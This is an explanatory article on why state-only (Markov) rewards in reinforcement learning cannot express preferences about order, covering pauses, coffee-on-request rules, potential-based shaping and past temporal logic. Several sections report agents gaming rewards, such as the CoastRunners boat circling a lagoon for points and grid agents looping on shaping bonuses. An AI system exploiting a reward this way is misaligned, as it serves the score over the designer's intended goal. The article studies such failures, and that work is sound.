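# Why rewards that see only the current state cannot express preferences about sequence

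## What a reward function sees and what it can express

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to what happens, and it defines the agent's task. Most reward functions compute this number from the current situation or from the step the agent has just taken. Many ordinary preferences concern order, such as wanting the agent to take a break between two jobs or to act only if someone has asked. Whether such a function can express these preferences depends on what counts as the current situation and on what "express" means.

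### A robot with two states

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (descriptions of the present situation), a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action in each state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate it with a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The state is the battery charge, which is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the charge is low it can also drive home and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, and if the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot.

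Sutton and Barto leave most of the quantities as symbols, so the numbers here are illustrative. A search normally earns a reward of 2, a wait 1 and a recharge 0. A search on a high charge leaves the charge high 80 per cent of the time and low otherwise. A search on a low charge ends in a rescue 40 per cent of the time. A rescue earns −3 and returns the robot to a high charge.

A trajectory is one complete run, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards weighted less:

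G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a robot that searches twice and then recharges collects 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 0 = 3.8. Discounting keeps the return finite when a run never ends. A robot that waits forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Since the transitions involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over all the runs that might occur.

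A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. It may use the history, meaning every state and action so far. *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) distinguishes these history-dependent policies from stationary, or memoryless, ones, which use only the current state. A memoryless policy is deterministic if it always picks the same action in the same state. The robot has two options when its charge is high and three when it is low, so it has six deterministic memoryless policies. The best of these is to search when the charge is high and recharge when it is low, which has an expected return of 16.9 starting from a high charge.

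### The two-histories test

A state-only reward, called a Markov reward in the technical literature, can take three forms. R(s) depends on the state, R(s,a) on the state and the action, and R(s,a,s′) on the state, the action and the next state. The robot needs R(s,a,s′) to receive different rewards for a low-charge search that ends in a rescue and one that does not. This extra detail matters little for expected returns because, as He and Cevher note, one can average the reward over the next states. A low-charge search then earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0 on average. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows all three forms but no dependence on history.

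A history-dependent reward, or non-Markovian reward, can also use earlier states and actions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to build one from a score u(h) for the whole history h. The reward at each step is the change in the score, u(h·t) − u(h), where h·t is the history with the latest step t added. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the score of the full run minus the score of an empty history, but computing them generally requires remembering the whole history.

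Now suppose the robot's motor overheats when the robot searches twice in a row, and the owner wants the robot to wait or recharge between searches. The owner subtracts 4 from the score for every search that directly follows another, so a search is worth 2 after waiting or recharging and −2 right after another search.

Two robots are in the same state, with a high charge, but one has just waited and the other has just searched. Both now search, and both batteries stay high. The owner wants to give a reward of 2 to the robot that had waited and −2 to the robot that had searched, but a function R(s,a,s′) receives the input (high, search, high) in both cases and returns one number. If two histories end in the same state, and the same next step deserves different rewards after each, no state-only reward is right for both.

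If all other rewards stay as they are, no reward for a high-charge search makes taking breaks better than both searching nonstop and waiting forever. If the reward is more than 1, the best policy searches at every opportunity. If it is less than 1, the best policy waits forever. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, so taking breaks is no better than searching nonstop.

### Why memory brings nothing under a state-only reward

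The failure is an instance of a general theorem. If there are finitely many states and actions, the discount factor is below 1, and the reward depends only on the state, then some optimal policy is always memoryless and deterministic. Jamieson's lecture notes *Statistical RL* give a strong form of the result, in which one such policy is optimal from every starting state.

Nothing the agent does now can change the rewards it has already collected. The states and rewards that can follow depend only on the present state and the actions to come, so the best way to continue from a high charge is the same however the robot got there. Discounting does not change this, because after any number of steps it shrinks all the remaining rewards by a common factor and leaves their ranking the same. Choosing between actions at random does not help either, since an average of several values never exceeds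 the largest of them. The agent can therefore fix one best action for each state and always take it. The proof also relies on the discount factor for a technical reason. *MDP Basics*, another set of lecture notes, credits it with guaranteeing that the long-run value of each state exists and is unique.

Lecture notes from UC Santa Barbara take a different route, and it shows more clearly where the order of events goes missing. The expected return under a state-only reward equals

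Σ ν(s,a) R(s,a),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action, and ν(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later occasions counting for less. So the return is a weighted tally. Timing affects the weights, but which step followed which appears nowhere in the formula. For any policy, however much it remembers, there is a memoryless policy (possibly a random one) with an equal expected return.

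One robot, which we call careful, searches on a high charge, then waits if the charge is still high, then searches again. On a low charge it recharges. Its expected return under the original rewards is 14.3. A second robot, which has no memory, searches with a probability of 58 per cent whenever its charge is high and also recharges when low. The two robots have exactly the same tallies, so they have the same expected return under the original rewards and every other state-only reward. No state-only reward can therefore favour the careful robot, even though the second robot immediately searches again 58 per cent of the time when a search leaves its charge high.

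The reward function's input is separate from the agent's memory, and fixing one does not fix the other. Under a state-only reward, a robot gains nothing from perfect memory. A robot with no memory cannot tell whether it has just searched, so even under the owner's history-dependent reward, the best of its six deterministic policies is to wait forever, for a return of 10. Under the same reward, a robot that remembers its last action can be careful and get a return of 14.3.

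### Three meanings of "express"

A reward expresses a preference when maximising the return ranks behaviour as the preference does. Researchers differ on what exactly the ranking should cover.

On the least demanding reading, a reward only has to make the wanted policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that a reward of 0 for the wanted action in each state and −1 for any other does this for any single memoryless deterministic policy. It works even for a perverse policy, such as waiting when the charge is high and searching when it is low. But a designer who can write down such a reward already has the policy. Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals by behaviour for much the same reason, since it leaves the agent little to do beyond executing the policy that defines the goal.

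Abel and colleagues extend this reading to a set of acceptable policies, each of which must beat every policy outside the set. They also point out that no reward can make one policy strictly better than another if the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. For example, a robot that starts with a high charge and always waits will never have a low charge, so what it would do at a low charge cannot affect its return.

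On a stricter reading, the reward must rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prefer this reading because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also correctly rank the flawed policies that training does find. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour, but it does not settle whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. On this stricter reading, the reward already cannot express the owner's preference for the careful robot over the coin-tossing one.

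The last reading compares individual trajectories by their returns. In a three-step run where the charge stays high throughout, suppose each search gives a reward of x and each wait gives a reward of y. A first run of search, wait, search has the return x + 0.9y + 0.81x, and a second run of search, search, wait has the return x + 0.9x + 0.81y. The first return exceeds the second by 0.09(y − x), so the first run ranks higher only if waiting gives more reward than searching. But in that case, waiting three times ranks above both. An owner who prefers the first run to the second, and the second to waiting three times, cannot get that order from any state-only reward.

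A state-only reward can therefore make any single memoryless deterministic policy optimal, but it cannot always express rankings or behaviour that needs memory. Abel and colleagues proved that, under each of the three readings of a task, there are tasks that no state-only reward can express.

### State and observation

All of this depends on how the state is defined. Sutton and Barto describe the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The battery charge meets this requirement if we only need to predict the next charge and how many cans will be collected next, but not if we also need to predict owner's payments that depend on the previous action.

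Enlarging the state solves the problem. If the state also records whether the last action was a search, there are four states instead of two, and the rewards of 2 and −2 become an ordinary R(s,a). The theorem applies again, and the best memoryless policy on the enlarged state is the careful one. This is called state expansion, and here it adds only one bit. At the extreme, a designer could make the entire history the state, which would turn every history-dependent reward into a state-only one. But then no state would occur twice, and the agent could not apply what it had learned in one state to another. Abel and colleagues doubt for a related reason that general history-based rewards are a sensible target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

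An agent may also have access to only part of the state. An observation is what its sensors deliver at one moment, and different states can produce the same observation. The online essay *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* gives the example of an agent whose reward grades the picture from its camera. Almost any situation could produce a black picture, so there is no correct grade for it. A reward that counts blue pixels may lead the agent to look at blue objects if it has no other way to obtain blue, but if it can display blue images to its own camera, doing so may earn more reward. The same reward function can thus encourage different behavior depending on what else the agent is able to do. A reward on single observations fails the two-histories test more often than a reward on states, because the two histories need only end in situations that look alike. Grading the last few observations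 together recovers some of the missing information, but the essay's argument still applies unless the number of observations is very large.

### The reward hypothesis

The practice of stating tasks as rewards rests on a conjecture by Richard Sutton known as the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can aptly be regarded as maximising the expected value of the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is the reward and "scalar" means that it is a single number. Bowling and colleagues, who trace the statement to 2004, observe that "received" may mean either that the agent computes the reward from its own observations or that an outside observer supplies it. They also connect the hypothesis to the work of John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability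 to achieve goals. They explain that if both he and Sutton are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI. Sutton's wording does not specify how much of the past the signal may depend on.

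## Pausing at a point and then continuing

A pause is the simplest case in which the right reward depends on the past. In an invented example, an agent walks down a corridor to a point P, and its designer wants it to wait there for exactly three steps and then go on to the goal. At P the agent has two actions. Waiting keeps it at P and earns a reward of p. Going on takes it to the goal, earns a reward of g and ends the run. The state is the agent's position, so an agent that has just arrived at P is in the same state as one that has already waited there for three steps.

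### Why no payment for waiting produces three waits

An agent that waits n times and then goes on has the return

V(n) = p + γp + … + γⁿ⁻¹p + γⁿg = p/(1 − γ) + γⁿ (g − p/(1 − γ)).

The term p/(1 − γ) is the return from waiting forever, and the bracket is the gap between leaving at once and waiting forever. The factor γⁿ shrinks with every wait, so V(n) moves steadily from g towards p/(1 − γ). It only falls if leaving at once is worth more, only rises if waiting forever is worth more, and stays flat if they are worth the same. With γ = 0.9 and g = 10, the returns are:

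| Waits before going on | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2 | 9.81 | 10 | 10.19 |
| 3 | 9.729 | 10 | 10.271 |
| 4 | 9.656 | 10 | 10.344 |
| Never goes on | 9 | 10 | 11 |

Three waits are never the unique best, and other values of p, g and γ do not help. The change in return from one more wait is

V(n + 1) − V(n) = γⁿ (p − (1 − γ)g).

One more wait earns p and delays the final reward by a step, which lowers that reward's discounted value by (1 − γ)g, or 1 with these numbers. After n waits, both amounts are scaled by γⁿ, which changes the size of the net gain or loss but not its sign. So if the first wait is worth making, the fourth is too. If the goal is further down the corridor, g is the discounted reward from the rest of the route, and the argument is the same.

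The two-histories test applies here too. The designer wants the agent to wait again after two waits and to continue after three, but the reward for (P, wait, P) is the same number after both histories. Choosing at random between waiting and continuing only averages the values in one column.

At p = 1, waiting three times is optimal, but so is every other number of waits. This expresses the preference at most on the least demanding reading of "express". Small changes in p also break the tie. The best policy waits forever at p = 1.001 and leaves at once at p = 0.999. If we compare individual runs instead, no value of p puts three waits above both two and four. At p = 1.1, four waits rank above three, and three above two. At p = 0.9, the order reverses.

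### What a deadline changes

The argument assumes that the agent can wait as long as it likes. Suppose instead that the run ends after T steps whatever the agent does, and that there is no discounting. Waiting n times and then going on is worth np + g, so with a positive p every extra wait adds to the return until only one step remains. On that last step the agent can collect either p or g, and it goes on if g is larger. With T = 4, p = 0.9 and g = 10, the best policy waits exactly three times and collects 12.7. (With discounting at 0.9, a payment of 0.9 is too small to hold the agent at P, and it leaves at once. A payment of 1.1 again makes it stay until the last moment.)

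So a designer can make the agent wait three times using a constant reward by choosing the right deadline. But the deadline fixes when the agent leaves P, so the number of waits depends on when it arrives. An agent that reaches P with six steps left will wait five times. The best action at P now also depends on the time remaining, so the state must include that time for a memoryless policy to use it.

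*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) includes a very similar task called the Last Moment problem. An agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every further step. The run ends after T steps, so the best plan is to stay for T − 1 steps and then jump. An agent can learn this if its input includes the remaining time. Otherwise it has to treat every moment in A alike, and its best fixed choice is to stay there. In the four-step corridor, the best fixed choice without the remaining time is instead to leave at once for 10, because never leaving earns only 3.6.

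Pardo and colleagues also distinguish time limits that are part of the task from limits that researchers impose only to make training more varied. For the second kind, they recommend that the learning algorithm add the estimated value of the last state when time runs out, as if the run had continued. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and p = 1.1, this would restore the original result, in which the agent waits forever. A designer who sees an agent pause and then leave during training should therefore check whether the time limit is the only reason.

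### Paying for every arrival

A designer who cannot get a pause by paying for waits might try to make P attractive in some other way, such as with a bonus b each time the agent enters P. This is still a state-only reward, because the step from a neighbouring square onto P identifies an entry. Let waiting and stepping off P earn nothing. An agent at P can now step off, step back on for the bonus, and repeat. With γ = 0.9, doing this forever is worth

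γb + γ³b + γ⁵b + … = γb/(1 − γ²) = 4.74b.

Going to the goal at once is worth 10, so the loop is better when b exceeds about 2.11. With b = 3, the loop is worth 14.2. With b below 2.11, the agent goes to the goal at once, as it would without the bonus. No value of b leads the agent to make a few trips and then go on, because k trips followed by the goal are worth 4.74b + γ²ᵏ(10 − 4.74b), which has the same form as V(n). The agent also gains nothing by standing still at any value of b.

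The best-known loop of this kind comes from the racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat trained to maximise the game's score. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

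*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the points for targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide an agent towards the real objective, and says that it changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. The boat's loop has the same structure as the one at P, because a target that reappears earns the same points again. But CoastRunners is weaker evidence about state-only rewards in general than it may seem, because the boat's designers had a suitable one available. A reward for crossing the finish line depends only on the current step, and with discounting it favours finishing quickly. The designer of the pause has no suitable state-only reward.

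*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reports experiments on how badly such bonuses interfere with learning. Agents with no memory, which saw only the squares near them, were trained to cross a small grid through a single opening in a line of wall or lava. In one condition they received a bonus for every step closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. Shuttling between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that repeating it earns about 2.0 after discounting, which is of the same order as the reward for reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and nearly every test run ended in a loop.

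A bonus can also trap a learner in a loop worth much less than the goal. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, used a game in which the agent must find an invisible path by trial and error, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. The reward for success is 1. In one variant they added a bonus of 0.1/128, or about 0.0008, each time the agent re-entered a tile it already knew. Collecting this bonus forever is worth about 0.16 at their discount factor, so the best policy is still to finish. Yet the success rates of the five types of network with memory fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. The effect depends on the task, since a similar bonus caused no such collapse in a second game. The threshold of 2.11 for the corridor therefore applies only to the best policy, and an agent that learns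 by trial and error may still get caught in the loop when the bonus is smaller.

### Shaping that removes the loop

There is a standard way to add guidance without creating profitable loops. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and adds to the reward for each step from s to s′ the amount

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this method, called potential-based shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

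Along a run, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, because each is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. Over T steps, the discounted sum of the added rewards is therefore γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. If the potential is zero where the run ends, or if the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

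Suppose P has a potential of 5 and every other square has a potential of 0. Entering P adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, like the earlier bonus, but stepping off P, whether to the goal or elsewhere, subtracts 5. Each wait at P subtracts 0.5. An agent that starts at P and leaves at once loses 5 from its return. An agent that waits three times first loses 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.729 × 5, which is also 5. Waiting forever loses 5 in total, and so does stepping off and on forever. Since every plan loses the same amount, their ranking doesn't change.

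Reversing the sign, so that the potential at P is −5, adds 5 to the value of every plan. Each wait earns 0.5, which looks like an incentive to pause, but going on to the goal now earns an extra 5, and delaying that reward reduces its value by exactly as much as the waits earn.

Bahrpeyma's (2026) review of reward shaping, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the theorem in both directions. Potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies in every discounted Markov decision process. Conversely, if an added reward depends only on the current step and must preserve the optimal policies without any assumptions about the environment or the original reward, it must be potential-based, apart from a positive rescaling of the reward. The theorem rules out an agent raising its overall return by looping. Individual steps around a loop can still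 earn positive shaping reward, as entering P does here, so Bahrpeyma corrects the common summary that a loop generates no shaping reward.

The designer wants to make pausing the best policy, but potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. If the original reward favours leaving at once, the shaped reward does too.

The guarantee also depends on the potential being zero at the end of a run. With p = 1.1, waiting forever is best. But if the goal has a potential of 2 and P has a potential of 0, going on earns 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, more than the 11 from waiting forever, so the best policy changes to leaving at once. This still does not produce a pause, because the nonzero potential at the goal only raises g.

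The guarantee also doesn't cover how well an agent will learn. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar turned the same measure of distance into a potential, 17 of 20 runs learned their task, compared with none under the plain bonus. On the map with lava, a potential based on the shortest walkable path raised final success to 93 per cent, from 76 per cent without shaping. But when they narrowed the agent's view on the map with a wall, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, although all 10 runs without shaping did. A negative potential creates a small reward for standing still, like the 0.5 for each wait above, which could explain the loops. When they shifted the potential to turn this reward into a penalty, 2 of 10 runs still failed, for reasons they leave open.

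### Counting the waits

One simple change is to give the arrival bonus only once. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for a milestone avoids repeated collection but can still change which runs the reward favours. This second effect is useful to a designer who wants a pause. Suppose p = 0 and only the first wait earns a bonus, of 2. Leaving at once is worth 10, waiting once is worth 2 + 9 = 11, and waiting twice is worth 2 + 8.1 = 10.1, so the unique best choice is to wait once and then continue. To give the bonus only once, however, the reward function needs a record of whether the agent has already collected it. This one bit of history is enough for a pause of one step.

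For a pause of three steps, the record added to the state must be a counter, with the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3". Suppose p is still 0 and g is still 10, and the agent gets a bonus of 5 if it goes on when the counter shows exactly 3. Waiting three times is then worth 0.729 × 15 = 10.935, against 10 for leaving at once. The other options are worse, with one wait worth 9, two worth 8.1 and four worth 6.56. The bonus has to make up for the delay, so 0.729 × (10 + bonus) must exceed 10, which requires a bonus above about 3.72.

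We can find the best policy by working backwards. At a count of 3, going on earns 15. At a count of 2, waiting is worth 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, which is better than the 10 for going on. Waiting is also better than going on at a count of 1, where it is worth 12.15 against 10, and at a count of 0, where it is worth 10.935 against 10. Beyond 3 the agent can no longer get the bonus, so it should go on. The policy "wait at 0, 1 and 2, otherwise go on" depends only on the present state, as the theorem about memoryless policies requires, because the state now includes the count.

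Other rewards based on the same counter also work. For example, a reward of 2 for each of the first three waits and nothing for later waits gives three waits a value of 12.71, compared with 11.9 for two and 11.98 for four. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes a general way to expand the state like this, in which a formula attached to each state tracks the relevant history. A counter like this one is also a small reward machine.

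Potential-based shaping is useful here. Bahrpeyma notes that its guarantee still holds when the potential is defined on an enlarged state. Suppose that the potential at each count is the best return available from there: 10.935, 12.15, 13.5 and 15 for counts of 0 to 3, and 10 beyond that. With the bonus of 5, each of the first three waits earns a shaped reward of 0, while leaving too early earns −0.935, −2.15 or −3.5, depending on the count. At a count of 3, going on earns 0 and a fourth wait earns −6. The agent is therefore penalized for every mistake on the step where it makes it. The preference for a pause still comes from the bonus, but shaping can make the pause much easier to learn. Computing these potentials requires knowing the solution in advance, so in practice a designer would have to use rough estimates.

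### Memory in the reward and memory in the agent

Adding the counter to the state gives the reward function a new input and lets the agent see the count. A designer can also do either one alone. The reward function might use a counter that the agent cannot see, or the agent might count its own waits while the reward does not depend on them.

An agent that has no memory and sees no counter can only wait with some fixed probability q each time it is at P. It waits exactly three times with probability q³(1 − q), which is largest at q = 3/4, at 27/256 or about 10.5 per cent. With that q, the average number of waits is three, but the agent leaves at once in 25 per cent of runs and waits more than three times in about 32 per cent.

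Such an agent cannot benefit from the bonus either. If it waits with probability q, the delays lower its expected return by q/(1 − 0.9q), which is at least q. The bonus of 5 adds 5 × 0.729 × q³(1 − q), which is never more than 0.54q. Any positive q therefore lowers the expected return, so the best policy for an agent that cannot see the counter is never to wait. Waiting would raise the expected return only if the bonus exceeded about 19.9, more than five times the 3.72 that is enough for an agent that can count. Even then, the agent would collect the bonus in only about 7 per cent of runs.

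An agent that can count can easily pause, but a state-only reward gives it no reason to. With p = 0 and no bonus, waiting three steps reduces its return from 10 to 7.29. At p = 1, its return is the same whether or not it pauses.

| | Agent that cannot count its waits | Agent that can count its waits |
|---|---|---|
| **State-only reward** | Waits exactly three times in at most 10.5% of runs, and gains nothing by it | Can wait exactly three times, but gains nothing by it |
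| **Reward that uses the count (bonus of 5)** | Leaves at once, for a return of 10 | Waits three times, for a return of 10.935 |

Three of the four combinations fail, and different failures can produce the same behavior. An agent that leaves P immediately may have a reward that doesn't depend on the count, or it may have the right reward but be unable to tell how long it has waited. Giving the agent a larger memory helps only in the second case.

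### When the present state is enough

Some pauses need no counter because something in the environment already shows when to go. Suppose a traffic light at P is red when the agent arrives, turns green after three steps, and stays green. The reward is 10 for going on at green and 0 for going on at red. Waiting for green is worth 7.29 on arrival and more on each later step, so the best policy is to wait while the light is red and go when it is green. The agent then waits exactly three times without counting. The reward can be state-only because the designer has replaced "wait three steps" with "wait until the light is green", and the colour of the light is part of the current state.

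A gate that stays shut for three steps makes the agent pause without a special reward. The agent cannot leave early, and discounting gives it a reason to leave as soon as it can. *Chronocooked* (Pednekar, Garrido-Pérez and colleagues, 2026) uses a cooking game with this structure to study whether agents can keep time. The agent puts an onion in an oven, which starts an invisible timer. Trying to take the soup out early has no effect, and the agent earns 1 for delivering the soup and 0 for everything else. The paper points out that an agent can do this perfectly without any sense of time by trying the oven on every step, so it records when each agent first starts checking. An agent that begins near the end of the cooking time has learned something about its length, while one that begins immediately may be relying on the oven to stop it.

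A written log is another substitute for a counter. If the agent makes a visible mark on the wall each time it waits, the marks become part of the state, and a state-only reward can give a bonus for continuing when there are exactly three marks. The reward depends on the marks rather than the waits. If the agent can draw three marks in one step, it will do that and continue, for the same reason that an agent rewarded for blue pixels may hold a blue picture up to its camera.

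Agents sometimes find such external records without any help. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019) describes an agent that learned to time intervals even though its network kept no information from one moment to the next. After the starting cue, it moved along a fixed path, so its position indicated how much time had passed. The paper compares this to the way some animals coordinate by leaving traces in their surroundings. An agent in the corridor could do the same only if it had room to move around near P, because nothing it can observe changes while it stands still.

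A signal that appears only once is harder to handle. Suppose the agent should stay at P until someone calls "continue". If it can leave on the step when it hears the call, the current observation is enough. But if the call comes while the agent is still on its way to P, on arrival it sees the same silent corridor as it would if no one had called. The reward function can tell these cases apart if the environment keeps a record of the call, but the agent also needs access to that record or a memory of its own.

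Researchers use tasks of this type to test memory in isolation. In the Passive T-Maze from *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), the agent sees a signal on the first step, walks down a corridor, and must turn the way the signal indicated when it reaches the junction. It receives an immediate penalty for wrong moves along the way, so it only has to remember the signal and does not have to work out which much earlier action caused a later reward.

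Malegaonkar and colleagues ran a similar test in which the agent has a narrow view and must first look for the object that indicates which way to turn. Guessing succeeds half the time. Three types of network with memory succeeded only 49 to 50 per cent of the time when the only reward was for turning the right way. Adding a bonus for unfamiliar observations, which encouraged them to explore and so to find the object, raised this to between 91 and 98 per cent. An agent without memory did no better than guessing in any condition, and reached only 50 per cent with the same bonus.

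## Delivering coffee only when it was asked for

Unlike a pause, which depends on what the agent did earlier, many everyday rules depend on what somebody else did. In the standard example, from *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996), an office robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it first.

### What a reward for delivered coffee encourages

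Suppose that at the start of each hour there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody asks for coffee (the numbers are invented). The request is spoken, so the office is silent again by the time the robot decides whether to make a cup. Making one carries a penalty of 4 for the robot. The owner values a requested cup at 10 and an unwanted cup at 0, and a request lapses at the end of the hour.

A state-only reward gives x for a delivered cup, whether or not anybody asked for it. If x is more than 4, the best policy is to deliver a cup every hour, and seven in ten of these cups are unwanted. If x is less than 4, the best policy is never to make coffee. Remembering every request doesn't help the robot, because a cup earns x either way. If the reward is instead 10 for a requested cup and 0 for any other, a robot that remembers requests earns 10 − 4 = 6 in the hours when somebody asks, or 1.8 per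 hour on average, and makes no unwanted coffee.

### A logic that looks backwards

There are infinitely many possible histories, so a designer can't list a reward for each one. *Rewarding Behaviors* instead describes the histories to be rewarded with formulas in a temporal logic of the past. Each formula is true or false of the history so far. The designer assigns each formula a reward, which the agent receives at every step where the formula is true.

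Let C mean that somebody asks for coffee at the current step, and G that a cup arrives at the current step. The logic adds four operators to the usual "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬):

- ⊖C, "previously C", means that somebody asked at the step before this one.
- ◇C, "once C", means that somebody asked at this step or an earlier one.
- □C, "always so far C", means that somebody asked at this step and at every earlier one.
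- ¬G S C, "not G since C", means that somebody asked at this step or an earlier one, and no cup has arrived after that request.

The first step has no previous step, so ⊖C and ⊖¬C are both false there. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) defines "once" and "always so far" in terms of "since". It also uses a short form, written here as ◇ₖC, to mean that C was true in at least one of the k steps before the present one.

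### Different ways to reward a cup

*Rewarding Behaviors* uses these operators to distinguish several rules that "reward the robot for coffee" could mean. In the following example, people ask for coffee at steps 2 and 6, cups arrive at steps 1, 4, 5 and 10, and k is 3.

| What earns the reward | Formula | Steps with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every cup | G | 1, 4, 5, 10 |
| The first cup only | G ∧ ¬⊖◇G | 1 |
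| A cup at most once every k steps | G ∧ ¬◇ₖG | 1, 10 |
| Any cup after a request | G ∧ ◇C | 4, 5, 10 |
| The first cup after a request | G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) | 4, 10 |
| Any cup within k steps of a request | G ∧ ◇ₖC | 4, 5 |
| The first cup after a request, if within k steps | G ∧ ◇ₖC ∧ ⊖(¬G S C) | 4 |

Rewarding every cup encourages the robot to deliver coffee nonstop. Rewarding only the first cup encourages it to deliver one as soon as possible and then stop. The formula ◇G gives a reward r at every step from the first cup onwards, but with discounting this creates the same incentive as rewarding only the first cup. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward is the same as for a single reward of 10r for the first cup.

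Under the rule "at most once every k steps", each extra cup restarts the wait, because the formula checks for any earlier cup, including cups that earned nothing. A robot that delivers at every step is therefore rewarded only once. To be rewarded as often as possible, it has to deliver a cup, stop for k steps and deliver another. This spacing suits medicine, and Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. The rule works much less well for a lasting condition such as a tidy room. If G means the room is tidy, the robot earns more by letting it get messy for k steps and tidying it again than by keeping it tidy. Another formula in *Rewarding Behaviors*, G ∧ ◇ₖ¬G, rewards up to k tidy steps in a row after a messy one, so the robot still gains from an occasional mess.

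If the robot is rewarded for "any cup after a request", a single request in the morning lets it earn a reward for every later cup. "The first cup after a request" is closest to what the owner wants, but if two people ask before the next cup arrives, the robot earns only one reward because the formula does not count requests.

A time limit encourages speed, but it also gives the robot a reason to abandon late orders. If delivery takes three steps and only two remain, the robot gains nothing by starting. Without the "first cup" condition, it can also earn up to k rewards for one request. *Rewarding Behaviors* suggests a graded version with separate rewards for delivery within one, two and three steps. The robot earns all three rewards if it delivers after one step and only the last if it delivers after three, so a slightly late delivery is still worth making.

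These rules withhold the reward for an unwanted cup but do not penalise it. That is enough in the office example because the robot already receives a penalty of 4 for each cup it makes. Without that penalty, the owner would also need a negative reward for G ∧ ¬⊖(¬G S C), which is true whenever a cup arrives and no earlier request is outstanding.

### Turning a formula into a larger state

Standard methods for solving Markov decision processes need a reward that depends only on the current state. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an algorithm that adds just enough history to the state to meet this requirement. The algorithm uses regression, which works out what must have been true one step earlier for a formula to be true now.

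Take the formula for the first cup after a request, G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C). If no cup arrives at the current step, the formula is false whatever happened earlier. If a cup does arrive, the formula is true exactly when ¬G S C was true one step earlier. To check that, the algorithm splits "since" into a part about one step and a part about the step before it:

¬G S C = C ∨ (¬G ∧ ⊖(¬G S C)).

If somebody asked for coffee at the earlier step, ¬G S C was true there. If nobody asked and a cup arrived, it was false. If neither happened, it had the same value as one step before. The same rule applies at every step, so the algorithm needs only one bit to store everything relevant about the past, namely whether ¬G S C was true at the previous step.

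Call the bit b. It is 1 if a request was outstanding just before the current step and 0 otherwise, and it starts at 0. Its next value is

b′ = C ∨ (¬G ∧ b).

A request sets the bit b to 1. A cup resets it to 0 unless somebody asks again at the same step. Otherwise, the bit stays the same. In the table's example, the request at step 2 makes b equal to 1 at steps 3 and 4. The cup at step 4 therefore earns the reward and resets the bit, so the cup at step 5 earns nothing.

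The algorithm attaches b to the state as a label. From each possible starting state, it finds every state that can follow, calculates its label, and repeats until no new combinations of state and label appear. The probabilities of moving between states stay the same. The reward is now 10 when G is true and b is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on the expanded state. *Rewarding Behaviors* proves that an optimal policy for the expanded problem is also optimal for the original one. To follow this policy, the robot only has to update the label at each step and does not have to store its history.

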